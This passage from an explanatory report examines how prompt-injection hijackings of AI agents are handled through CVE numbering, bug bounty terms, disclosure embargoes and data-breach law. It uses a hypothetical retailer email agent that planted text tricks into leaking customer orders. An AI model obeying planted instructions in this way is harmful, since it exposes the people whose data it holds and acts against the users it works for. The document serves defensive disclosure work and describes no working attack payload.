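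She was also referring to a pilot that concerns flaws found by AI, not flaws in AI. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, selected developers can assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in other companies' products. The pilot is to run for six months before a formal review. A developer must supply reproducible evidence and may not assign a number if the product's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, it can assign and publish one after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. If a developer's model discovered that an email agent from a small supplier that isn't a CNA could be hijacked, the developer could number the flaw this way. For flaws in its own agents, it would still rely on its ordinary powers as a CNA.

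### The retailer's agent under the rules

CNAs should not assign CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This rule doesn't exclude the email agent in the demonstrated case, because it is on sale. If the retailer had built the agent for its own use, the researcher would probably get no number, however severe the flaw.

This has a clear security impact, because somebody who could previously only email the retailer can now read its order database. The researcher's test customers are invented, but the definition requires only a flaw that somebody can exploit.

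Whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability also depends on who gave the agent access to every order. CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly when the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, but not when an authorised user has made a well-documented change to the defaults. The researcher's report therefore has to state whether the agent had access to the whole database by default or the researcher turned it on. A clear warning may also spare the supplier a CVE number, because a CNA may decline to assign one to a default that is widely known and consistently documented. According to the vulnerability database Vulners, a CNA withdrew a number for Claude Code because the program's help text contained a warning to run a certain mode only in trusted directories.

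Rule 4.1.6 then affects how the researcher should describe the problem. The researcher could accurately describe the same test as "this email evades your filter" or "any sender can obtain any customer's orders", but the first description invites a refusal, while the second identifies a missing limit.

The database login and the model's response to planted text may also count as two vulnerabilities, because CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. The login is the supplier's responsibility. If the supplier is a CNA and traces the other problem to the model, it must notify the model developer. If the developer is also a CNA, the supplier must let the developer decide first whether to assign a number to that problem. The developer might regard the model's response as a safety matter outside its policy, so the researcher could get a number for the login and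 none for the model. If nobody can tell whether the two problems can be fixed independently, the CNA should assign a single number.

If the supplier denies a researcher's private request for a CVE number, the researcher can dispute the denial, or publish the findings and ask again. If the supplier doesn't respond to the second request within 72 hours, the matter goes to a Root. If the Root learns of this immediately and agrees with the researcher, the agent should have a CVE number within about six days of the second request.

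A CVE record must include at least one affected product, the type of weakness and a link to a public description. It should also list fixed versions. Dates can replace version numbers, which helps with a hosted agent that the supplier updates without telling anyone. But the required fields don't include an attack success rate, the model's settings or the number of test runs, so a reader of a minimal record couldn't tell whether an agent obeys every planted email or one in fifty.

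If the supplier releases a better filter but the attack still works occasionally, rule 4.2.8 lets the CNA either treat the remaining problem as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. For an agent whose resistance to hijacking changes with every update, this could produce a series of CVE numbers or a single record that stays open for years.

If the agent had access to the whole database by default, the researcher has a strong case for getting a CVE number for that access. The case for getting one for the particular email that exploited it is much weaker.

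### The catalogue entry for prompt injection

A record has to give the type of weakness, so the CNA also needs a suitable entry from CWE, the catalogue of weaknesses. The obvious choice is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. The catalogue places it under CWE-77, the entry for command injection. Contributors first proposed entries on prompt injection in 2023, and CWE-1427 grew partly out of a 2024 submission by Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian.

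CWE-1427 describes a flaw in how a product is built. MITRE calls "prompt injection" an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether or not the attack works because of this weakness. A CNA therefore can't assume that every successful injection belongs under CWE-1427. Under the entry's guidance, the CNA should confirm that the product failed to neutralise input when it built the prompt, and consider another weakness if the mistake was instead trusting the source.

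That advice is hard to apply to hijacking, because a customer service agent, for example, can't refuse to read emails from strangers. "Neutralization" is also an optimistic term, because according to the entry, a model often can't tell which instructions are malicious. One possible solution is to list more than one weakness. A November record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program, lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, which fits hijacking fairly well.

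These difficulties shouldn't delay a CVE number, because the August CVE rules let a CNA temporarily leave out the type of weakness if it can't determine one. But inconsistent labels make hijackings harder to find later, since a search for CWE-1427 will miss those filed under another entry and include unrelated flaws. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October, may help a little because, according to CWE's *News &amp; Events* (2026), the catalogue can now record that two weaknesses overlap.

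### The working group's playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to produce specific advice on AI for more than two years. It formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and minutes from the programme's governing board (CVE Board, 2025) show general support for a blog post explaining its recommendations.

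By 1 October, when the CVE Board (2025) discussed it, the document had become a draft playbook for organisations releasing AI products. It covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, which can let a malicious model file run code when a program loads it. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Participants discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The Board also backed a plan to put case studies on the CVE website.

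The playbook does not appear to have been published since. The August 2026 rules list other documents for CNAs to consult, but not the playbook. CVE Program (2026) has notes from a July forum on AI, which cover AI as a means of finding flaws and don't mention the playbook either.

The best clue to its contents is Zafran's account of the group's early conclusions. The group suggested that injections that essentially bypass detection generally shouldn't get numbers, but that those that produce a classic security problem, such as the exposure of personal data, can. This matches the distinction between an email that evades a filter and an agent that gives strangers access to customers' orders, and it would be easy to turn into a worked example. Until the programme publishes one, each CNA has to decide for itself which injections get numbers, and many will be deciding about their own products.

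### Weakness or vulnerability

Security researchers disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) answers a post by Joseph Thacker, who holds that it usually isn't. Miessler first presents the opposing case with an analogy. If someone pumps poisoned water into a garden, the poison is the attack, the plants' susceptibility to it is the vulnerability, and the hose is the means of delivery. For the email agent, the vulnerability would be its power to send out every customer's orders, and the planted text would be a way to reach that power.

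Miessler disagrees, and compares injection to the danger the Pope faces when he walks through a crowd. The Pope's job requires him to be close to thousands of strangers, but this still makes him vulnerable, and calling the danger inherent discourages people from considering alternatives, such as a body double. The argument is a good one when a security team is assessing its own risks, which should certainly include injection. It is less persuasive when applied to CVE numbers, because a catalogue of particular flaws in particular products gains little from an entry that applies to all the products.

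Miessler also argues that consistency requires calling prompt injection a vulnerability. Everyone calls SQL injection one, he writes, citing CWE-89, and both result from confusing commands with data. But CWE lists general weaknesses, so SQL injection has a CWE number, while a particular program that allows it gets a CVE number. Treated the same way, prompt injection would have CWE-1427 and the retailer's email agent would get its own CVE number. Miessler acknowledges that ordinary language has no equivalent of parameterised queries, the standard precaution against SQL injection. The supplier of a hijackable agent is therefore less to blame than a programmer who forgot to use them, but under rule 4.2.7 the lack of a remedy is no reason to withhold a CVE number.

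Others, including David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, treat injection as a permanent weakness to design around. That is sound engineering advice, and it is compatible with assigning CVE numbers to flaws in individual products. If a competent supplier should expect the model to obey planted text sometimes, then an agent that can empty a customer database after obeying one email has a design flaw of its own. Suppliers would misuse the argument if they cited the general weakness to dismiss every report about a particular product.

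A related dispute is whether CVE numbers should be assigned to AI models or only to the frameworks and applications that use them. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for assigning a number to a model: whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users identify and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no, because attacks exploit the way models normally respond to input. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. Its main exception is a model that someone has backdoored by poisoning its training data, because the damage is then confined to particular weights.

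NVIDIA's conclusion is mostly right for hijacking, but parts of its argument are weak. NVIDIA describes CVE numbers as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the rules recommend assigning numbers even when there is no fix. Susceptibility is also not the same in all models, as the Gray Swan contest showed, and the CWE entry lists training that doesn't account for malicious input as one way the weakness can arise. Customers choosing a model would want to know how susceptible it is, but a CVE record is a poor way to tell them because it lists versions as affected or unaffected, and every model in the contest was affected. Published test results would be more informative.

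Applications are easier to judge. According to NVIDIA, an application is at fault when it doesn't "detect or bound" hostile input. Under rule 4.1.6, failing to detect one attack usually doesn't qualify an application for a CVE number, but failing to limit the attack's effects can. If only applications get numbers, a record for one supplier's agent doesn't alert other suppliers, whose agents may be open to the same planted text. Someone still has to tell the model developer, who may be able to make all of these agents harder to hijack.

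*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a 2025 essay, objects to reporting injections one at a time. It argues that blocking one prompt creates an illusion of security, because another will work soon afterwards, often the same day. It recommends treating injections like malware. When defenders find a new malicious program, they share its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, as quickly as possible, rather than privately reporting the program to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. The essay would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

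The experiments largely support the complaint about blocked prompts, since new attacks kept getting past defences that had stopped the old ones. The malware comparison is weaker. A hash identifies an exact file, and an attacker can change a planted email's hash by adding a comma. Malware also often needs a person to run it, while the retailer's agent acts on an email that nobody chose to trust. Immediate sharing of an attack helps attackers as well as defenders. Since an attack that breaks a robust model often works on others, publishing it could endanger the customers of several companies at once.

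The essay's preference for reporting architecture fits the CVE system better than its title suggests. A CVE record must link to a public description of the vulnerability, but that description doesn't have to include a working attack. The researcher could tell the email agent's customers that any sender can obtain any order, while keeping the wording of the email private.

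## What disclosure and bug bounty policies cover

A CVE number only identifies a flaw. To get the email agent fixed, the researcher has to report the flaw to a company that can change the agent, usually on terms that the company wrote. Those terms determine which hijacking reports earn a bounty and when the researcher may publish.

### What four companies pay for

OpenAI has the most specific rule. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT Agent. The attack must work at least half the time and make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a hijacking could earn more if the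 company treats it as an ordinary security flaw. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its security bounty to as much as $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, and up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional ones.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's AI bounty in *How we're securing the AI frontier* on 6 October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying attacks: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for those that steal sensitive data. If a flagship Google agent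 had been running the retailer's inbox, a researcher could therefore have earned more for the deleted contracts than for the leaked customer records.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, pays between $250 and $30,000. It excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, which implies that a planted email can qualify if it harms its recipient. The amount depends on how Microsoft classifies the result. Information disclosure earns at most $12,000 and "inference manipulation" at most $8,000.

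That programme covers the Copilot that people use with personal accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and other office programs, had its own bounty only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. A researcher who hijacks the office version now may get only the standard award in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, which is $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw. These priorities are strange, because the office version probably reads more mail from strangers and has access to more valuable files than the personal one.

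Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. A hijacking involves both kinds of problem, because the model responds badly to some text and the software around it then carries out the response. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan received $100 from Anthropic and $500 from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub for reporting hijackings that stole credentials, and that neither company published an advisory. Anthropic updated its documentation in response to Guan's report. Its policy now offers $100 for reports that lead to such updates, while Microsoft generally pays nothing for such reports.

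In the table, a dash means that the term is unconfirmed.

| Policy and date | Indirect injection covered? | Consequence required | Reproducibility | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, 25 March 2026 | Yes, by name | Harmful action or leak of the user's sensitive information | At least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Anthropic bounty, 7 May 2026 | Not mentioned; model responses excluded | Working attack on infrastructure or code | Steps that Anthropic can reproduce; no minimum rate | $100 for a documentation change; no other amounts in the policy text | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
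| Google AI bounty, 6 October 2025 | Yes, by example | Unwanted action, changed account or data, or stolen data | — | Up to $20,000 for changes, $15,000 for theft | — |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty, 7 April 2026, under general terms of 20 November 2026 | Yes, if it affects someone other than the attacker | Security impact of at least moderate severity | On the latest version; no minimum rate | $250 to $30,000 | Outline after the fix; attack details 30 days later |

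The companies pay bounties based on an attack's consequences, so a researcher earns nothing for getting a model to obey a harmless planted sentence. The CVE working group reportedly made a similar distinction between evading a filter and exposing personal data.

### Unreliable attacks and known problems

OpenAI's 50% rule makes reports easy to check, because a reviewer will probably see a qualifying attack work within a few runs. But it excludes less reliable attacks that could still do a lot of damage if an attacker repeats them.

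The announcement also doesn't specify the number of runs. An attack that works in five runs out of ten could have a true success rate between about 19% and 81%, so the researcher and OpenAI could honestly disagree about whether the email qualifies. The researcher can avoid the dispute by rewriting the email until it works nearly every time, but OpenAI won't know about the problem in the meantime. A lower success-rate threshold for attacks with more serious consequences would make more sense, as long as the researcher reports how many runs failed.

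Rules about known problems could exclude even more hijackings. In an earlier set of AI bounty criteria, Google (2023) ruled out payment for issues it already knew about. Microsoft's Copilot terms typically exclude categories of flaw for which the company is investigating broad mitigations. Anthropic is working on a general fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, and it warns researchers that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. It also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause.

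Such rules are reasonable for ordinary software, where a supplier shouldn't have to pay 50 people for finding the same bug. But nearly every hijacking has the same cause, the model's failure to separate commands from data, and every supplier knows about it. If suppliers applied the rules broadly, they would pay for almost nothing. They evidently don't, but a researcher can't be sure of this before doing the work. Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" and allows one request for review, within 30 days.

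Microsoft's general terms also contain a better rule, under which the company may pay up to ten awards when the same vulnerability appears in several products and each needs a separate fix. Applied to hijacking, this would mean paying for each agent that needs its own limit on access, however similar the planted emails are.

### Embargoes and deadlines

A deadline stops the supplier from indefinitely prolonging the embargo, the period of secrecy before a flaw is published. CERT/CC has traditionally published 45 days after its first report to the supplier. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given suppliers 90 days to produce a fix and, if they do so in time, has waited a further 30 days before releasing technical details. Finders may wait longer if a fix is nearly ready, or publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. Publishing without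 a fix is risky, but it lets customers protect themselves and gives suppliers a reason to hurry.

Company terms can remove that pressure. Microsoft requires researchers to keep bounty reports confidential until it has fixed the flaw, and to withhold attack details for another 30 days. A researcher who at any time sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty. Researchers can opt out of the bounty programme, but then they cannot be paid. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Its policy sets no time limit for that confirmation, although Anthropic also tells researchers to follow the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts its bounty.

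These terms are harder to apply to hijacking because it is unclear when a flaw counts as fixed. Suppose a supplier reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 2%. It could call the flaw fixed and let the researcher publish an attack that still works 2% of the time, or it could keep working on the flaw for years while the researcher stays silent. Either decision would be defensible, and under Microsoft's terms, Microsoft makes it.

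Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* take a more realistic approach to a different class of problem. They distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature and require protections against misuse. The embargo on a hijacking could similarly end when the supplier has limited what the agent can do or told customers how to limit it themselves. A supplier can often restrict a database login within an ordinary 90-day deadline, but waiting for a model that never follows planted instructions would postpone publication indefinitely.

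Researchers also want credit, which encourages them to publish early. For flaws that Claude finds, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before revealing the details. The hash doesn't disclose the flaw, but it lets Anthropic prove later that it already had the finding when it published the hash. A researcher could use the same method to claim credit for a planted email while keeping the wording secret for as long as it remains dangerous.

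### One attack on several suppliers

When a flaw affects several suppliers, they normally try to publish on the same day, because the first fix may show attackers how to exploit the other products. A coordinator has to identify the suppliers, get them to keep the flaw secret until that day, and persuade the slowest one to keep up. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre are an example. Google researchers warned Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news got out on 3 January. Spectre resembles the hijacking of AI agents in that it exploited a general method of building fast processors, so suppliers could reduce the danger but couldn't easily eliminate it.

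Only a few large companies make processors, though, while any software company can build an agent on somebody else's model. A researcher can't find all those companies, and an embargo that included them all would soon leak. It is more practical to test an attack on the most widely used models and tell their developers, who can at least make many agents harder to hijack at once. In the public contests, attacks that succeeded against the most robust model often worked on the others, which supports this approach.

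Confidentiality terms can keep researchers from warning other developers about an attack. Microsoft bars researchers from disclosing a bounty report to third parties before the fix. Read strictly, this prevents someone who has already reported an attack to Microsoft from warning Google about the same attack. Anthropic's policy is clearer because it lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. Until Microsoft adds such an exception, the safest course is probably to notify every developer at the same time.

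Payment rules can also discourage researchers from warning others. Microsoft pays for a flaw in third-party software only if the flaw affects a Microsoft service and the researcher hasn't reported it to the software's maker. The company wants to avoid paying twice for one flaw, but a researcher who tells the maker, the party best placed to fix it, loses Microsoft's payment. For Copilot, Microsoft directs people to report vulnerabilities in the OpenAI model to OpenAI. A researcher who sees only that Copilot obeyed a planted email may not know whether the flaw is in the model or in Microsoft's software.

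### Reporting the retailer's email agent

Suppose the researcher's planted email hijacked the test agent in 14 of 20 runs. The researcher sends the supplier the email, the settings and all 20 results, explains that the agent's login can open every customer's orders, and proposes to publish in 90 days. The supplier replies within three days, as CISA recommends, and reproduces the attack the same day.

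The researcher may never be paid. If this small supplier has no bounty, the model developer's bounty is unlikely to cover the report. OpenAI's safety bounty is for problems in its own products, and Microsoft's bounty for the office Copilot excluded agents that users had designed insecurely. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes a possible alternative, a bounty for AI models and applications that offers $1,000 to $5,000 for injections that make an application disclose data it shouldn't. But rewards are most reliable for the big developers' own agents, so products like the retailer's probably get less outside testing.

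In the second week, the supplier has to decide whether to warn the 301 firms that use the agent. Once warned, the firms could cut the agent's access to their order databases the same day. But a warning sent to 301 firms will leak, so sending it privately is nearly the same as publishing it. The supplier should still send it, leaving out the wording of the email, because attackers already know that agents follow planted instructions, while many customers may not know how much their agent can access.

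By day 60, the supplier has released a version whose login gives access only to the orders of the customer who wrote in. The email still makes the model request other people's orders in 10 of 20 runs, but the database blocks the request every time. The model developer has had the email for weeks but has no complete fix. On day 90, the researcher publishes which versions have the unrestricted login, which version restricts it, and both sets of test results, but keeps the email private.

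If the supplier had done nothing by day 90, the researcher should still publish the part about the login, because an indefinite embargo would protect the supplier's reputation better than its customers. Attackers would learn that the agent is a good target, but all 301 firms could disconnect it from their databases without the supplier's help.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing an agent can look much like attacking one, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Hijacking an agent to expose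 customer records fits the usual idea of security research fairly well, but testing whether planted text can make an agent give its user bad advice is less clearly covered. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher.

Companies can promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their AI systems. On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary, standard version of this promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it also agree to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised research. Microsoft has its own version, which treats research within its bounty terms as authorised and waives conflicting rules on its sites. However, Microsoft warns that it can't bind anyone else.

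A hijacking test often involves companies other than the agent's supplier. The researcher might send the planted email through one company's mail service to an agent that runs on a second company's servers and uses a third company's model. The supplier can authorise the test, but the model developer could still treat it as a breach of its terms of use and close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In its safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention account suspensions.

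Anthropic requires researchers to leave other people's accounts alone, do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw, and keep none of the data they reach. This is why the researcher in the retailer's case uses made-up customers. Such a test can't show whether a particular firm has configured its agent safely. To find that out, the retailer would have to authorise a test of its own system, which might expose real customers' details if it succeeded. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* warns that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable breach, and suggests that written authorisation may help distinguish a test from a breach.

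### Reporting flaws beyond security bugs

Some researchers want a disclosure process for AI flaws in general, including biased decisions and other failures that involve no attacker. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) argues that ordinary vulnerability disclosure suits such flaws badly because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use unless it reveals an easy way past the filter. With hosted models, users also can't see which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce a flaw once the supplier has changed the model.

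Their proposed remedy, coordinated flaw disclosure, adds a process for judging whether a reported flaw is valid. The developer would state what the model is meant to do in a model card, a public document about the model, and judges could compare the model's behaviour with that purpose. This addresses a weakness in the bounties, where the supplier both sets the standard and applies it. Cattell and Ghosh point out that a supplier may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check, and that a submitter may make normal errors look like serious flaws. For the email agent, a published commitment never to show one customer's orders to another would give the judges a definite standard to apply.

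*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard report forms, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects. The shared infrastructure is the part no company can adopt alone, and it would help most with hijacking because a researcher could submit an attack once instead of negotiating with each supplier.

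Adoption has been partial. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts some problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, although SecurityWeek describes it as limited to issues that lead to material harm. Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks and other model safety problems at a separate address. It has also offered bounties of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, as described in its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

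The most serious objection to going further is volume, because a supplier that invited reports of every kind of flaw would have even more to read. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, writes that invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed Google's reviewers, and the company stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under that programme. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a similar flood, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Rewarded reports may be increasing too. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*, Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, up from $17 million to 344 a year earlier.

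However, hijacking reports are easier to sort than most. A supplier can automatically run the submitted email through a test agent 100 times and ask a person to look only if the agent does something it shouldn't. Reports of biased decisions can't be sorted this way, because someone has to decide what a fair decision would have been.

The other common objection, that nobody knows what counts as a "flaw", matters less for hijacking because hijacking is a narrower category. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to tell a legitimate report of bias from a biased report. OpenAI's definition of hijacking, in which a third party's text makes an agent take a harmful action or leak data, is already precise enough for a reviewer to apply. Other suppliers could adopt it, preferably without the 50% rule, and debate wider flaws later.

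## When a hijacking is a data breach in law

Breach notification is compulsory, unlike disclosure policies and bug bounties, but it applies only when personal data is affected. A hijacking can therefore cost a company a lot of money without having to be reported, while one that does little harm can still require notification.

Which law applies depends partly on where the affected people live. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that are based in the EU or sell to people there, while each American state's law protects that state's residents. Suppose the retailer with the email agent has customers in both the EU and the United States.

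### What the GDPR counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or that lets someone see the data without authorisation.

The leak case easily meets most of this definition. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so the customers' names, addresses and order histories qualify. The agent sent them to a stranger whom the retailer had never authorised to see them. The definition includes accidents, so the retailer doesn't have to establish anyone's motive, which helps when the cause is hard to determine afterwards. The disclosure would still count if the agent had sent the records because of a muddled instruction, with no attacker involved.

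The definition covers more than leaks. Guichet.lu's *Personal data breach*, a Luxembourg government page, divides breaches into those affecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same properties security specialists use to define a vulnerability. If a planted email made the agent change customers' delivery addresses, the change would be an integrity breach even if no outsider saw the addresses.

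The retailer's best chance of arguing that it has nothing to report lies in the words "breach of security".

### Misusing a permission the agent really had

Because the agent stayed within its permissions, the retailer could argue that its security worked as designed and that the agent merely used the data badly.

Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, gives this argument some support. It explains that processing data without a legal basis infringes the GDPR but doesn't necessarily cause a data breach if there is no security incident. For example, a retailer that sells its customer list to an advertiser may well be breaking the law, but its security hasn't failed, because the list went where the retailer intended.

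In the leak case, nobody at the retailer wanted the records to go to the attacker. Valid permissions also don't rule out a breach, because many ordinary breaches involve them. ISW Legal's *GDPR Glossary* lists misaddressed emails as an example of a breach. An employee who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong customer was allowed to open the file and send email, but the mistake is still a breach.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has also published guidelines that analyse 18 invented breaches. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, considers them representative of real breaches. In one, a departing employee copies client data and later uses it to lure the clients to his new business. The EDPB treats this as a breach of confidentiality that the company must report to the regulator, although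 the employee needed the data for his job and had permission to open it.

Another of the 18 is even closer to a hijacking. A caller poses as a telephone company's customer, answers the security questions correctly and asks the call centre to send future bills to a new email address. The worker follows the company's procedure and makes the change, acting as a confused deputy much like the retailer's agent. In the EDPB's view, the company must notify both the regulator and the real customer.

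The Dutch data protection authority made a similar distinction in August 2024, after companies reported that employees had entered patients' or customers' data into AI chatbots. It considered this a data breach if the employees had broken their employer's rules. If the employer's policy allowed it, the authority said, it was not a data breach but was often still illegal. The employees were entitled to open the data in both situations, so the distinction depended on whether the employer had approved entering it into a chatbot.

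A GDPR notification doesn't depend on anyone being at fault, so a supplier can't rule one out by arguing that every agent sometimes obeys planted text and that a successful attack shows only that security performed at its expected level. That argument resembles the CVE rules' advice against assigning CVE numbers to evasions of imperfect defences. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak doesn't by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate. The retailer can therefore report the leak without admitting that its defences were poor.

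Any remaining doubt probably counts against the retailer. According to Freshfields' *What kind of data breaches are relevant under the GDPR*, a company has to prove that what people would ordinarily call a data breach falls outside the legal definition. The leak is almost certainly a breach under the GDPR, though this conclusion rests on the definition and on analogies with deceived employees, not on a ruling about an AI agent.

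### Who must hear about it, and how fast

Under Article 33, a company must notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, if the breach is likely to create a high risk for the affected people, the company must also tell them without undue delay, though there is no fixed deadline in hours. The company must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

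The risk depends on what someone could do with the data. Possible harms include identity theft, financial loss, discrimination and damage to reputation (EDPB, 2025). The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) give an example relevant to retailers. A list of customers who receive regular deliveries may not be very sensitive, but a list of those who have paused deliveries while on holiday would be useful to burglars. The guidelines also rate the risk higher when the recipient may be malicious.

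In the leak case, the recipient made an effort to get the data and could use the order histories to write convincing phishing emails, so the retailer should notify the authority. It is less clear whether the retailer must tell all 4,000 customers. It would have to check what they had bought, because orders for pregnancy tests or incontinence pads reveal much more about a person than orders for socks.

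The 72 hours begin when the company is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB allows a short investigation before that point. Suppose a customer complains on Monday about a strange email, and at 10 a.m. on Tuesday the retailer finds the forwarded records in the agent's sent folder. The retailer has until 10 a.m. on Friday to report the breach. It will probably not know by then that hidden text in a question about a parcel caused the leak, but Article 33 lets it report what it knows and add the rest later.

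### Proposed changes to the GDPR deadlines

The EU may soon relax these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

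The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, kept the higher threshold in its May compromise draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the draft, companies would still have to document the breaches they don't report. The EDPB would draw up a common list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk, and review it at least every three years to take account of new security threats. A review could add hijacked agents to the list, so that each company wouldn't have to decide for itself within a few days whether a hijacking is likely to create a high risk.

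The changes are not yet law. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they want each country to have its own entry point for reporting incidents instead of a single EU-wide one, and talks with the European Parliament must wait until the Parliament has agreed on its own position. Cornelißen reported in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the Parliament would probably do so in February 2027. That now looks optimistic, because divisions within the largest political group have paused the Parliament's negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

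At present, the retailer in the leak case would have to report that an attacker had obtained 4,000 ordinary clothing orders. Under the proposal's higher threshold, it could reasonably conclude that the risk isn't high, record the leak internally and tell nobody. The regulator would then learn of the hijacking only if it asked to see the retailer's records.

### Why many American state laws would not cover the same leak

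American state breach laws usually cover only listed types of data. They differ on whether a breach requires an outsider to acquire the data or only to access it, and on whether a company that expects no harm must still give notice.

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code requires a company to notify residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes this has happened. It has no general exception for breaches that seem harmless. Section 899-aa of New York's General Business Law also covers unauthorised access. To decide whether access has occurred, a company may look for signs that an unauthorised person viewed, used or altered the information. Both states generally give companies 30 days from discovery to notify the people affected.

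In the leak case, the attacker has both accessed and acquired the records, because they are in his inbox. The distinction between access and acquisition would matter more if a planted email made the agent share a private folder of customer files through a public web link. If the retailer could tell from its records that a stranger had opened a file in the browser, but not whether he had kept a copy, New York's law would more clearly apply than California's.

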